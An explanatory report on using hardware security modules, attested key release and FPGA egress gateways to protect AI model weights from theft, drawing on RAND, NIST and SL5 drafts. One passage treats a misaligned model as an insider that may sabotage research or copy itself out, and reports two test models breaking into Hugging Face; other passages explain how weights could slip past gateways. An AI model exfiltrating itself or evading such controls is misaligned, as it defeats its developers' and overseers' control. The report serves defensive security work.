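# Hardware security modules and FPGA gateways for controlling AI inference and access to model weights

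## What are HSMs and FPGA gateways, and what could they control?

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and uses them internally, so they need not leave it in readable form. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner can configure its logic circuits after manufacture. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already keep their most valuable keys in HSMs, and makers of network equipment already use FPGAs to process traffic at high speed. Security researchers now propose using both to secure large AI models. An HSM would control which machines can decrypt a model. An FPGA-based gateway, which all traffic between two networks must pass through, would control what leaves the machines running the model. HSMs and FPGAs are on the market, but most designs that adapt them to AI are still proposals or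 draft standards.

The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers that it learns during training and that hold its abilities. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) singled them out because a thief who has them needs little else besides knowledge of the model's architecture and hardware for inference (running the trained model to produce output). RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), against a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A thief can also strip out the safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres. Hardware controls of this kind are therefore useful only for models whose weights are still secret. Once a developer publishes the weights, its own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to a Microsoft and NVIDIA paper summarised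 in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026).

### One request and two choke points

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The storage zone holds data and models. The computing zone holds the accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do the arithmetic. The access zone connects the site to outside networks, and administrators configure everything from the management zone.

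Suppose a company runs a chatbot whose weights fill one terabyte and sit encrypted in the storage zone. When a server starts up, it fetches the encrypted file and requests the decryption key. Giving a machine the key after it has met stated conditions is called key release. Key release is a choke point, a place that every use of a protected resource must pass through, because the file is useless without the key. An HSM suits this point because it can keep the master key inside its casing and apply the same rule to every machine that requests access.

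Enforcing the rule requires a way to identify approved machines, which two further hardware features provide. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system, so even an administrator should not be able to see them. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity and the software it runs. The chip computes a fingerprint of its software as it boots and signs that fingerprint with its own private key. The key holder then checks the fingerprint against a list of approved software before releasing anything.

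In the simplest arrangement, the host (the ordinary computer that the accelerator plugs into) decrypts the file and copies the weights to the accelerator. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would rule this out by keeping the data encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. Either way, the weights are readable in the accelerator's memory for as long as the server runs the model, so the server needs the key once per loading, not once per question. An HSM that controls the key's release therefore controls who can run the model but not what the model does afterwards.

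When the customer's prompt arrives, the access zone checks the account and passes the text to the computing zone, where software splits it into tokens. The accelerator runs the tokens through the weights, computes one new token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Software turns the tokens back into words, and the reply leaves through the access zone.

The other choke point is egress, data leaving a protected system. Controlling it is promising because model weights are far larger than replies. A 750-word reply takes up about five kilobytes, and the weights in this example are about 200 million times larger. A gateway that limits outgoing data to a modest rate, enough for replies, can therefore make weight exfiltration (the unauthorised copying of weights out of the system that holds them) very slow.

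An ordinary firewall can also count bytes, but it does so with software running on a processor. A processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out in turn, so an attacker who finds a flaw in how it handles a message can sometimes make it run the attacker's own instructions. An FPGA is less exposed to this attack because it processes data without fetching instructions. Instead, a file called the bitstream configures its blocks of logic and the wiring between them into a circuit that the data flow through. Most of this advantage is lost if an engineer configures the FPGA to act as a processor. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip whose circuits are permanently fixed at the factory, so nobody can reprogram it, even to repair a mistake. An FPGA's owner can fix mistakes by loading a corrected bitstream, but an attacker who gains the right to load bitstreams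 could load a malicious one. RAND suggests FPGAs for most links between protected machines and the outside, and ASICs where the interface is especially stable.

A data diode is cruder and harder to subvert. It is a link that physically lets data travel in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A single diode cannot carry two-way traffic, but RAND recommends using diodes to send monitoring logs to a separate network, where an intruder on the serving machines cannot edit them.

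### Three requirements from 1972

In 1972 James P. Anderson wrote a planning study for the US Air Force on how one computer could serve users who were not all allowed to see the same secrets. He described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, and set three requirements that security engineers still use. The mechanism must be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A control that fails any of these requirements may still slow an attacker, but nobody should rely on it to stop one.

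"Always invoked" is the requirement that organisations most easily break, because a single unguarded route is enough to bypass the control. A spare copy of the weights on a badly protected server defeats key release, however good the HSM, and RAND lists such copies among its 38 ways of stealing a model. Thiergart remarked in May 2025 that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A gateway can likewise be bypassed through any other link, which is why RAND's stricter levels have staff remove Wi-Fi modules and fill USB ports with epoxy.

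Tamper-proofing an HSM depends mostly on its casing and on who may change its rules, while tamper-proofing an FPGA depends mostly on who may load a bitstream.

Simple rules are easier to verify. A circuit that counts outgoing bytes and stops at a limit is small enough to examine exhaustively. A gateway that had to recognise dangerous content would probably need its own AI model, which nobody could examine that thoroughly. RAND recommends such filters, but groups them with measures it considers less reliable than most of the others on its list.

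A mechanism can also meet all three requirements and still enforce a bad rule. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position in the file. An engineer could copy the whole model by calling this seemingly harmless function enough times. Thiergart and colleagues use the term "composition attack" for any attack that chains individually authorised operations to leak data, and note that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

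### Who the controls are meant to stop

If an outside thief, such as a criminal group, copies the encrypted weights from storage, the copy is useless unless the HSM releases the key. If the thief breaks into a machine that already holds readable weights, the gateway limits how much they can send out. Neither choke point stops a paying customer from collecting the model's replies and using them to train an imitation, because those replies pass through the gateway as legitimate traffic.

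Insiders are harder to stop because their jobs may require access to the weights. RAND's approach is partly to limit how many people have that access. It would let at most 100 people run their own code near the weights with limited output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. An HSM that releases a key only when several people approve prevents any one employee from making that decision alone. An egress limit guards against theft by an approved employee, but it does little to protect small secrets. Thiergart described a Google engineer who had left with more than 500 documents on chip design, and she noted that a valuable algorithmic idea may be a few lines of code, which fit easily under any limit that still lets replies through.

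When the adversary is a customer who hosts someone else's model, that customer owns the building, the network and the administrator accounts. A gateway at the edge of that network is therefore controlled by the party it is supposed to restrain, unless the developer can seal it and detect interference. The main safeguard in this case is key release, in which the developer keeps the master key and releases a working key only to a chip that proves by attestation that it runs approved software. TS 104 033, a published specification from the European standards body ETSI, already lists hardware-bound decryption and separate key management for each tenant among the services of an AI computing platform, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). Key release is weak against physical attacks, because a hosting customer can open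 the machine, and Thiergart and colleagues observe that the threat models of commercial accelerators exclude such attacks.

A state can do everything the other attackers can and can also attack the controls themselves. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND asked experts how likely various attackers were to succeed against an average technology company. The experts gave a criminal syndicate at most a 20 percent chance of getting an agent hired there, and a top state operation more than 80 percent. These figures are rough averages of the experts' opinions, which differed most about the strongest attackers. Against a state, both choke points need protection from flaws planted during manufacture, as well as from burglars and bribed staff.

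An AI system acting without authorisation starts on the inside. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat that may sabotage research or copy itself out, although their draft contains no measures specific to it yet. Straight Arrow's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reported that two OpenAI models under internal test broke into the AI library Hugging Face in July 2026. The keys have already been released by the time a model is running, so controlling their release helps only if the model tries to start an encrypted copy somewhere else. Controlling egress matters more. A limit on volume stops a terabyte of weights from leaving quickly, but the commands for breaking into another computer are small enough to get through, so the gateway must also restrict which destinations and kinds of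 message are allowed. Thiergart does not think that any system could contain a superhuman AI indefinitely, but she argues for strong containment to gain time.

### RAND's security levels and the SL5 draft

RAND's 2024 study turned this range of attackers into five security levels, based on interviews with 32 experts. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The measures that bear on the two choke points get steadily closer to hardware:

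| Level | Attacker to withstand | Main measures at key release and egress |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption of stored weights as far as practical |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Stronger encryption, with all keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard; one option caps researchers' total output, for example at 1 percent of the weights' size a year |
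| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | TEEs; FPGAs or ASICs on all external interfaces; hardware limits on output, for example 5 percent of the weights' size a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or weights held only in HSM-like devices made for AI |

The SL4 limit is looser than the SL3 limit because it covers all connections combined, while the SL3 limit applies to one kind of research access. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are extremely useful and compatible with normal work, or ineffective and damaging.

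The HSM-like device that RAND proposes for SL5 would do much more than an ordinary HSM. An ordinary HSM guards a key, and once a server has the key, readable weights exist outside the HSM. RAND's device would hold the weights themselves, run inference and limited fine-tuning inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and have no function for outputting the weights. It would therefore control both key release and egress. RAND considered this far more robust than its other proposals, by analogy with the root keys of certificate authorities, and expected all production use at SL5 to depend on it. But RAND knew of no existing implementation and left large questions open, such as whether and how GPUs should synchronise weights during training, and how to stop an attacker from extracting the weights through gradients (the correction signals that training computes) and inference results. The idea was still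 at an early stage, as shown by RAND's request for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, which defines only four levels.

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible for the time being. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps some work on SL4. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 controls that an organisation could put in place within six to twelve months. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 study's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

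The most detailed account of SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 whose members include engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists the group's main products as a draft technical standard and a roadmap. The task force wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

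Version 0.1 of its standard, labeled "Preliminary Draft", appeared in March 2026. It adds to NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and chips. The acknowledgments include security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not imply endorsement. Thiergart and colleagues place the weights in Weight Enclaves, which are isolated network segments for the systems with direct access to protected weights, inside a larger network with no outside connection. Hardware limits each enclave's outbound bandwidth, but the draft does not specify the limit. It also leaves unresolved whether operators can credibly certify their own sites and whether accelerators with the necessary security features will arrive in time.

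A network with no outside connection suits a laboratory that uses its models for its own research, but not a public chatbot. Thiergart's talk listed the question of whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as unsolved. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing sites built only for inference, with strict partitions, data diodes and protocols verified by mathematical proof. The report argues that these sites could be built today with proven technology. Because they would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, it recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin.

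## How can an HSM control who decrypts model weights?

An HSM can control access to a whole model by protecting one small key. In this method, called envelope encryption, a data key encrypts the weights, and a master key that stays inside the HSM encrypts the data key. The operator can then store the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key together on ordinary disks, because a thief who copies both still can't decrypt the weights without the HSM.

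### Why there are two keys

Before the one-terabyte chatbot model from the earlier example goes into service, a trusted machine generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the weights with it. The machine sends the data key to the HSM, gets it back encrypted under the master key, and erases its own unencrypted copies of the key and the weights. When a server later loads the model, it fetches the encrypted weights from storage and sends only the encrypted data key to the HSM, so the HSM handles a few dozen bytes per load instead of a trillion.

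Passing the weights through the HSM would be slow, because manufacturers design HSMs for small secrets. It would also have little benefit, because the HSM would have to send the decrypted weights back to the server that runs them. Server processors have circuits for AES, the standard cipher, so they can decrypt a large file quickly once they have the data key.

An operator can replace the master key by re-encrypting only the data key, which takes a moment. Replacing the master key does not help if the data key has leaked, because the leaked key still opens every copy of the file that it encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns against using one key for too many copies of a model. It adds that weights are large enough to exceed what a cipher can safely encrypt under one key. AES-GCM, a widely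 used form of AES, has a related limit of about 69 gigabytes per operation, so a terabyte of weights must be encrypted in at least 15 separate pieces.

Envelope encryption does not protect copies that the operator never encrypted. Training outside a TEE leaves unencrypted weights in the developer's own storage. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those copies as soon as the encrypted version exists or moving training into a TEE.

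Servers rarely talk to an HSM directly. They send requests to a key management system (KMS), software that applies the operator's rules and passes approved requests to the HSM. A machine then gets the weights by satisfying a policy, and nobody needs to know the master key, so attackers will target the policy check instead. If the KMS runs that check outside the HSM, an intruder who takes over the KMS can order the HSM to decrypt any data key it protects. Running the check inside the HSM's casing prevents this, but it adds code to a component that should contain as little as possible under Anderson's third requirement.

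### How a server obtains the key

Weight Custody Manifest, a specification by OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in TEEs, gives the most complete public sequence of steps for controlling who decrypts model weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes these steps, and the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design uses a shorter version of the same sequence.

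The server starts a loader program inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The loader fetches the data key, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Anyone with access to the machine can read the loader's code, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise the developer to keep secrets, including the model's architecture, out of it. One loader can then serve many models and needs few changes.

The loader requests a challenge from the key broker, the service that decides whether to release the key. The challenge is a random number that the broker will accept only once. Without it, an attacker could record a valid attestation from a healthy machine and replay it later from a machine they control.

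Next, the loader generates a temporary key pair inside the TEE. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays in the TEE's memory, can decrypt it. The processor then signs an attestation that contains the challenge, the public key and the loader's fingerprint, called its measurement. All the loader's messages travel through the host, which may be hostile. If the signature did not cover the public key, the host could substitute its own key and read the broker's reply.

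The weights will end up in the GPU's memory, so the broker may require an attestation from the GPU as well. Otherwise the host could connect a GPU with its protections switched off and read the weights there. What the GPU can attest to depends on its design. Some accelerators could receive encrypted weights and decrypt them on their own, so the CPU would never hold the decrypted weights. Others share an encrypted channel with a TEE on the CPU, which decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so both chips have to attest. An accelerator with neither feature receives the weights unencrypted from the CPU, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". When both chips attest, their attestations must come from the same launch. Otherwise an attacker could combine a good attestation from one machine's CPU with a good one from another machine's GPU.

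The broker then checks the chain of certificates from the chip's signature up to the manufacturer, which stops an attacker from faking a chip in software. It also compares the measurement with the owner's list of approved software, which stops, for example, a loader modified to write the weights to disk. It should also reject a TEE running in debug mode, because debug mode lets the host read the program's memory.

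A matching measurement identifies the loader but does not show that it is safe, so people have to establish that beforehand. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose that the model's owner and the hosting company both audit the source code, then each compile it and confirm that the results are identical. If one party compiled the program alone, it could add a hidden function for copying weights, and the broker would approve the altered program because its measurement was on the list.

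Approval also has to expire. Manufacturers revoke certificates when they learn of a flaw in a chip or its firmware, so the broker must check the revocation list to avoid accepting signatures from flawed hardware. Freshness checks reject evidence that is too old. The owner must also remove retired software from the approved list. If the owner retires a loader because of a security hole but leaves its measurement on the list, an attacker can start the old loader, pass every check, and break in through the hole. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack (an enclave here is a TEE with its program).

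If everything matches, the broker encrypts, or "seals", the data key with the loader's temporary public key. Only that launch of the loader can decrypt the reply, so neither the host relaying it nor another identical server can read the data key. Ideally, the HSM both recovers and seals the data key internally, so the broker's software never holds a readable copy.

The loader opens the sealed message and decrypts the weights inside the TEE, where the host cannot access them. The host can still stop the machine or cut its network connection.

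All these checks depend on the chips keeping their signing keys secret. If an attacker extracts a key from the hardware, signatures made with it look exactly like genuine ones, as Help Net Security points out.

### Approvals, leases and revocation

A broker that checks only hardware and software would release the key to any approved machine at any time, so operators can add rules about people and time.

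In quorum approval, a sensitive operation goes ahead only if at least m of n designated people agree. One way to enforce this is to give each person a card with a signing key and have the HSM count valid signatures on the request. Another is to split a secret among them. In the scheme Adi Shamir published in 1979, a 2-of-3 split makes the secret the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer picks the line y = 7 + 3x at random. The three people receive the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point alone is useless, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders modulo a large prime number, and for a threshold of m they replace the line with a polynomial of degree m − 1.

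Shamir's method suits backups of the master key because the parts are useless until enough people combine them. Signatures are safer for everyday decisions because the HSM never has to reassemble the key. With either method, a 3-of-5 rule means that an attacker has to corrupt three people, but the absence of any three stops the operation. Raising the threshold makes theft harder but also makes delays more likely.

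In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for two people to authorise sensitive operations on protected models or their keys. At least one of them must hold the draft's highest clearance for operations on weights. The draft accepts either split secrets or approval workflows, and lets each organisation choose which operations need two people. Requiring two people to approve every loading of the weights would be impractical for a chatbot on thousands of servers that restart at all hours. A large operator would more plausibly require a quorum to approve a new loader, a new site or a batch of servers, and let the broker handle individual loadings within those limits.

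A key lease limits how long an approval lasts. Ordinary data centres already issue passwords and certificates that expire within hours or days unless renewed. Leases are harder to apply to weights because the HSM cannot delete them from a server. The loader has to erase the data key and the weights itself when the lease expires, using a clock that the host cannot slow down. A lease therefore works only while the loader remains intact, so it can stop a customer whose contract has ended but not an attacker who has broken into the TEE.

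The length of the lease also determines how long a service can run without its HSM. Without leases, a running server keeps working when the HSM fails, because the weights are already in memory. New servers and servers that have crashed cannot start, so a power cut that restarts the whole site during the outage would take the chatbot offline. With leases, running servers also stop once their leases expire. A shorter lease makes revocation take effect sooner, but it leaves less time to restore the HSM before servers stop. Suppose each lease lasts 24 hours and the loader renews it every six. If the HSM fails just before a renewal, the server can run for another 18 hours. If the owner revokes permission just after a renewal, the server can run for another 24.

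Operators reduce the danger by running several HSMs with the same master key, though an attacker then needs to break only one of them. They may also be tempted to save an unencrypted data key for emergencies, but anyone who obtained it could decrypt the weights without the HSM's approval, which key release is meant to prevent. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline by default and connecting it only when a server needs to load the weights. This gives an attacker fewer chances to send it requests, but restarts are slower.

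The owner can revoke access for one server, one version of the loader or a whole customer. The owner can also destroy the master key, which makes all encrypted copies of the weights unreadable wherever they are, provided nobody kept the data key. That would be a useful last resort against theft, but a saboteur could use it to destroy the owner's own copies, so requiring quorum approval would make sense.

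Pattern Labs and Anthropic also want the KMS to log every use of the key that decrypts the weights. If 100 servers restarted overnight and the log has 101 key releases, someone should find out who received the extra one. RAND recommends data diodes for monitoring logs, which would help stop people from editing the records of their own key use.

These rules are only as secure as the procedure for changing them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that anyone who may edit the decryption policy can in effect decrypt the model, because they can add themselves to the policy. Their example is an attacker who takes over an administrator's account on Amazon's cloud service. The attacker finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, grants the stolen account permission to decrypt, and downloads the model, all while the HSM works correctly. A quorum is therefore most useful for approving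 changes to the policy, including changes to the list of approved measurements and the HSM's firmware.

### Designs for the cloud, the customer's site and the single server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote mainly about a developer who runs a model on another company's cloud. Their paper describes a reference design, not a deployed system, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell the kind of TEE the design needs. They consider three places where the KMS could run.

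The cloud company's own key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option, since it may already support rules about trusted execution environments (TEEs). But the company also runs the machines that apply those rules, so a developer who does not trust the company with the weights gains little by relying on it to enforce them.

If the developer runs the KMS on its own machines, the cloud company has no say in who can decrypt the weights. The developer must then build the KMS securely, reach it over an outside network, and check attestations correctly, a step where mistakes are common. An attacker can still target whoever administers the developer's machines, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic seem to go too far when they say this arrangement also eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy.

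The KMS can also run inside the inference TEE, so that the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this. This is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage. The KMS might have to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory, and if it lost power without a backup, the key would be lost. This design also has no conventional HSM, so the master key's security depends on the TEE alone.

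In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest standard for the harder case of a customer that insists on running the model on its own premises or in a national cloud. The model's builder signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machines prove they meet those conditions. The builder can withdraw access later if the conditions change. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Help Net Security that existing confidential AI "protects the customer from the model", while the new standard protects the model from the customer.

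It is a developer preview. All 91 of its public tests pass, but they check the protocol's logic against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The downloadable demonstration runs the broker and the workload in a single ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds. That is better evidence, but it comes from the vendor, and a builder would still need to test the customer's actual machines. OPAQUE also does not claim to have solved physical attacks by the customer.

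Other companies are selling or designing similar arrangements. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which a broker releases the model's key to containers, the standard packages in which data centres run software, after attestation. Each container runs inside its own hardware-protected virtual machine. Corvex (2026) announced early availability of a service for running models on rented GPUs, where the model's builder keeps the keys until the host passes attestation. The company says that readable weights exist only in protected GPU memory, never in the server's main memory. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lets customers keep their encryption keys in their own HSMs and can supply attestations for a customer's key system to check before it releases anything. These customer-held keys protect only stored data. CoreWeave says it intends to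 add protection for data in use across CPUs, GPUs and the links between them, and it expects the first NVIDIA Rubin systems for this in the last quarter of 2026.

In all these designs the data key leaves the HSM and enters a server. Microsoft has tried to avoid that by putting an HSM in the server, a chip called Azure Integrated HSM that Russinovich (2024) announced in *Securing Azure infrastructure with silicon innovation*. According to Russinovich, a program that uses a distant HSM must either send every operation across the network and wait, or retrieve the key and hold it locally, where it may no longer have the protection of FIPS 140-3 Level 3. The chip performs the operations inside the server and gives each program a separate partition. The program can use a key through the chip but cannot read it.

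Microsoft's later announcement, *Enforcing trust and transparency*, says the chip is part of every new Azure server and that all customers will be able to use it through a coming generation of virtual machines. Microsoft has published the firmware and an outside audit. It says it designed the chip to meet Level 3, which is a design goal rather than a certification. The chip supplements Microsoft's central key services, which still manage the keys and set the policies.

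A local HSM would help protect model weights by keeping the data key inside the chip. If the key sits in a server's memory, an intruder who extracts it can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights anywhere, long after the operator has repaired the server. If the key stays in the chip, the intruder has to decrypt the weights on that server while still in control of it. The chip does not protect the decrypted weights, which sit in memory like any other data, so an intruder who controls the program using them can copy them. Microsoft presents the chip as protection for keys in general, so a developer would have to combine it with a TEE and attested key release to protect a model. The chip supports the TDISP standard for binding it securely to confidential virtual machines, which should make that combination easier.

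### A key store inside the accelerator

Thiergart and colleagues want to move the last step onto the accelerator. Their draft requires each accelerator that handles protected weights to contain a secure element, a small separate circuit that stores keys and that the host cannot access. The manufacturer would burn an identity key into the chip, and the accelerator would use it for its own attestation, which a remote party could check without trusting the host.

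A broker could then seal the data key to the accelerator without involving the CPU. The draft also requires the accelerator to cut off the host's access to accelerator memory before decrypting anything, and to encrypt its results before restoring that access. A large model spans many accelerators, so they would have to authenticate one another directly and encrypt the links between them. The draft extends protection against tampering to the computing cores and their memory, where the weights are readable, and suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack.

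Commercial accelerators do not yet meet these demands. Thiergart and colleagues note in their draft that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a TEE in the CPU to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in the CPU can expose the weights. They cite Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, as evidence that an accelerator can work without the CPU's protection. Since new security features take years to reach a chip, they urge AI companies to press their suppliers while the designs can still be changed.

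### After the key is released

A server needs the key only once each time it loads the weights, so the HSM cannot monitor how anyone uses them afterwards. If the operator revokes the server's permission, the server cannot load the weights again, but a copy already in memory keeps working. To remove that copy, the operator has to shut the server down, or the loader has to delete the weights when a lease expires. A developer whose model runs in a customer's building cannot switch the server off in person, so it has to rely on the customer or on the lease.

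The approved software can also contain bugs, and NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against flaws in the application. An attacker who exploits such a flaw can run code inside the TEE, alongside the weights. The attacker does not need physical access, because the loader has to process text from untrusted users. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads this text could give an attacker control of the TEE or leak its memory.

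If a data key leaks in this way, the operator has to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and delete the old files. This protects only the copies the operator still controls. A thief who has both the old encrypted file and the leaked key can still read the weights, and a thief without the key may keep the file in case the cipher or the KMS is broken later.

After releasing a key, the HSM can influence what happens to the weights only through its choice of which software receives the key. An owner can approve a loader that has no function for exporting weights and can connect only to a short list of services. Amazon's TEE product supports such a list, but the list is in a configuration file for a program that runs on the host, outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that operators may make the list too broad or forget to update it. Their threat model also assumes that the attacker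 already controls the host, so the owner cannot rely on the list to stop the attacker from sending out stolen weights.

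## How does an FPGA gateway filter traffic leaving an AI cluster?

An FPGA gateway is a separate device on the network cable that lets out only messages that fit a fixed format, so the owner does not have to trust the host to restrict outgoing traffic. It parses each message into fields, checks every field against a rule, and builds a new message from the fields that pass. Armed forces already use similar devices between secret and less secret networks, but complete gateways for AI clusters are still proposals.

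### Where the gateway sits

A gateway can check only what it can read, so what it can filter depends on where it sits relative to the encryption. When a customer uses the chatbot from the earlier example, a protocol called TLS encrypts the prompt and the reply while they cross the internet. A gateway on that stretch can read the addresses on each packet (the unit in which networks carry data), as well as the packet's size and arrival time. It can therefore block unknown destinations and count bytes, but it cannot distinguish a reply from a piece of the weights, because encryption makes both look random.

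The operator can avoid this by putting the gateway at the cluster's outer boundary, between the cluster and the server that handles TLS. That server decrypts each prompt before passing it inward and encrypts each reply only after it has cleared the gateway. Becrypt's *AP-XD Technical Product Overview* (2026), a datasheet for a commercial checking appliance, also shows decryption and content checks as separate stages. Dahlstrom and Taylor (2022), in *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes*, put encryption and inspection on the same FPGA. One circuit encrypts an outgoing packet while another inspects the readable original, and the chip discards the encrypted copy if the inspection fails. This way, no machine beyond the gateway has to encrypt the text.

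Inspection reduces the customer's privacy. Some services encrypt a prompt all the way into a TEE so that even the operator cannot read it. A gateway outside the TEE can then inspect only addresses, sizes and timing, unless the customer trusts it with a key.

The operator could instead put a gateway at each server's network card. There it can identify which server sent a message and stop an intruder from moving between servers, which a gateway at the boundary cannot do. But replies are a minority of the traffic there. A large model may span several servers, which exchange huge arrays of numbers while they compute each token, and a server that is starting up receives the weights. A gateway cannot hold this traffic to a text format or a low limit. If the accelerators encrypt their links to one another, as the draft SL5 standard requires, the gateway cannot read the traffic either.

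Filtering at the network cards also means covering more routes, because AI servers often have several cards and GPUs have direct links that use none of them. The cluster boundary is therefore the better place for detailed parsing, while gateways at the network cards suit simple rules about which machines may contact each other.

### One reply through the circuit

Suppose the operator of the chatbot decides that every reply must have exactly four fields:

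| Field | Size | What the circuit accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Request number | 4 bytes | The number of a request that is still waiting for an answer |
| Status | 1 byte | 0 (finished), 1 (more to come) or 2 (refused) |
| Length | 2 bytes | Any number from 0 to 8,000 |
| Text | The number of bytes given in the length field | Valid UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text |

A 750-word reply with 5,000 bytes of text makes a 5,007-byte message. An ordinary network packet holds about 1,500 bytes, so the message arrives in four pieces. The gateway removes the network's addressing information and stores the pieces until the message is complete, because it cannot take back bytes it has already forwarded. A chatbot that displays words as the model produces them would send many short messages with status 1 instead of a single long one.

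The circuit then parses the message. It starts in a state that accepts only a request number. After four bytes, it moves to the state for the status field, then to the state for the length field. It loads the length, 5,000, into a counter and subtracts one for each byte of text. The message must end when the counter reaches zero.

Engineers can write such rules as a formal grammar and have software turn the grammar into a circuit. Dahlstrom and Taylor give the example of a toy format with an "a", one or more "b"s and a "c". The circuit accepts "abbc" and rejects "ac" and "abbbx". Their software also handles JSON, a common format for web services. JSON data can be nested, so the parser needs a stack to track which structures are still open. The full JSON grammar had about 325 rules and 689 states, and checking every byte slowed the prototype's link from gigabits to megabits per second. The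 four-field format needs only a few states, which is a good reason to define a simple format for the gateway even if the public service uses JSON.

If any field breaks its rule, the gateway discards the whole message and sends an alert to a separate monitoring network. Suppose an intruder takes over a server and tries to send out weights. A message with status 7 fails immediately. A message with 3,000 bytes of weights attached after the text fails because it continues after the counter reaches zero. But if the intruder encodes the weights as letters and puts them in the text field, the message passes, because the circuit cannot check whether the letters form meaningful text.

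Next, the gateway rebuilds the message from scratch. It writes in the request number from its own list of waiting requests. It adds one of the three status codes and its own count of the text bytes, then copies the text. It also writes new network headers, so no data from the old ones gets through. Finally, it adds 5,007 bytes to a running total, checks the total against the bandwidth cap and forwards the message to the TLS server.

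The meter has to handle any weights that get past the parser. Base64, a common encoding, turns three bytes into four text characters, so an 8,000-byte text field can hold 6,000 bytes of weights. At that rate, the intruder needs about 167 million replies to send out one terabyte.

### Rebuilding instead of searching

A gateway that enforces a fixed format removes everything the format has no room for, including hiding places the designer never thought of, so it does not have to recognise an attack. A filter that searches for forbidden content needs a description of that content in advance. The operator could give it samples of the weights, but an intruder could make the samples useless by compressing or encrypting the weights.

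Rebuilding a message is safer than checking it and forwarding the original, because two programs can interpret the same bytes differently. For example, a JSON message might contain the status field twice, first with the value 0 and then with 7. If the checker uses the first value and the receiving program uses the second, the receiver acts on an unchecked value. Rebuilding prevents this because the new message has only one status field.

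Rebuilding a signed message can invalidate its signature, because the signature fails if even one byte changes. Becrypt advertises that its appliance avoids modifying data. That preserves signatures, but the checker then has to reject every ambiguous message.

Neither method establishes that the content is harmless. Dahlstrom and Taylor's automatically generated parsers check only syntax, the arrangement of the bytes. Programmers add functions by hand to check rules about meaning, such as a sensible range for a temperature reading.

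### Circuits, processors and DPUs

The four-field parser is small enough to analyse completely. Apart from the stored message and the list of waiting requests, it holds little more than its current state and a two-byte counter. Engineers can use a model checker, a program that examines every state a design can reach, to prove that no byte reaches the output port unless its message has passed every rule. They could not do the same for a filter running on a general-purpose operating system. The Linux kernel alone has more than 30 million lines of source code, although no single machine uses all of them.

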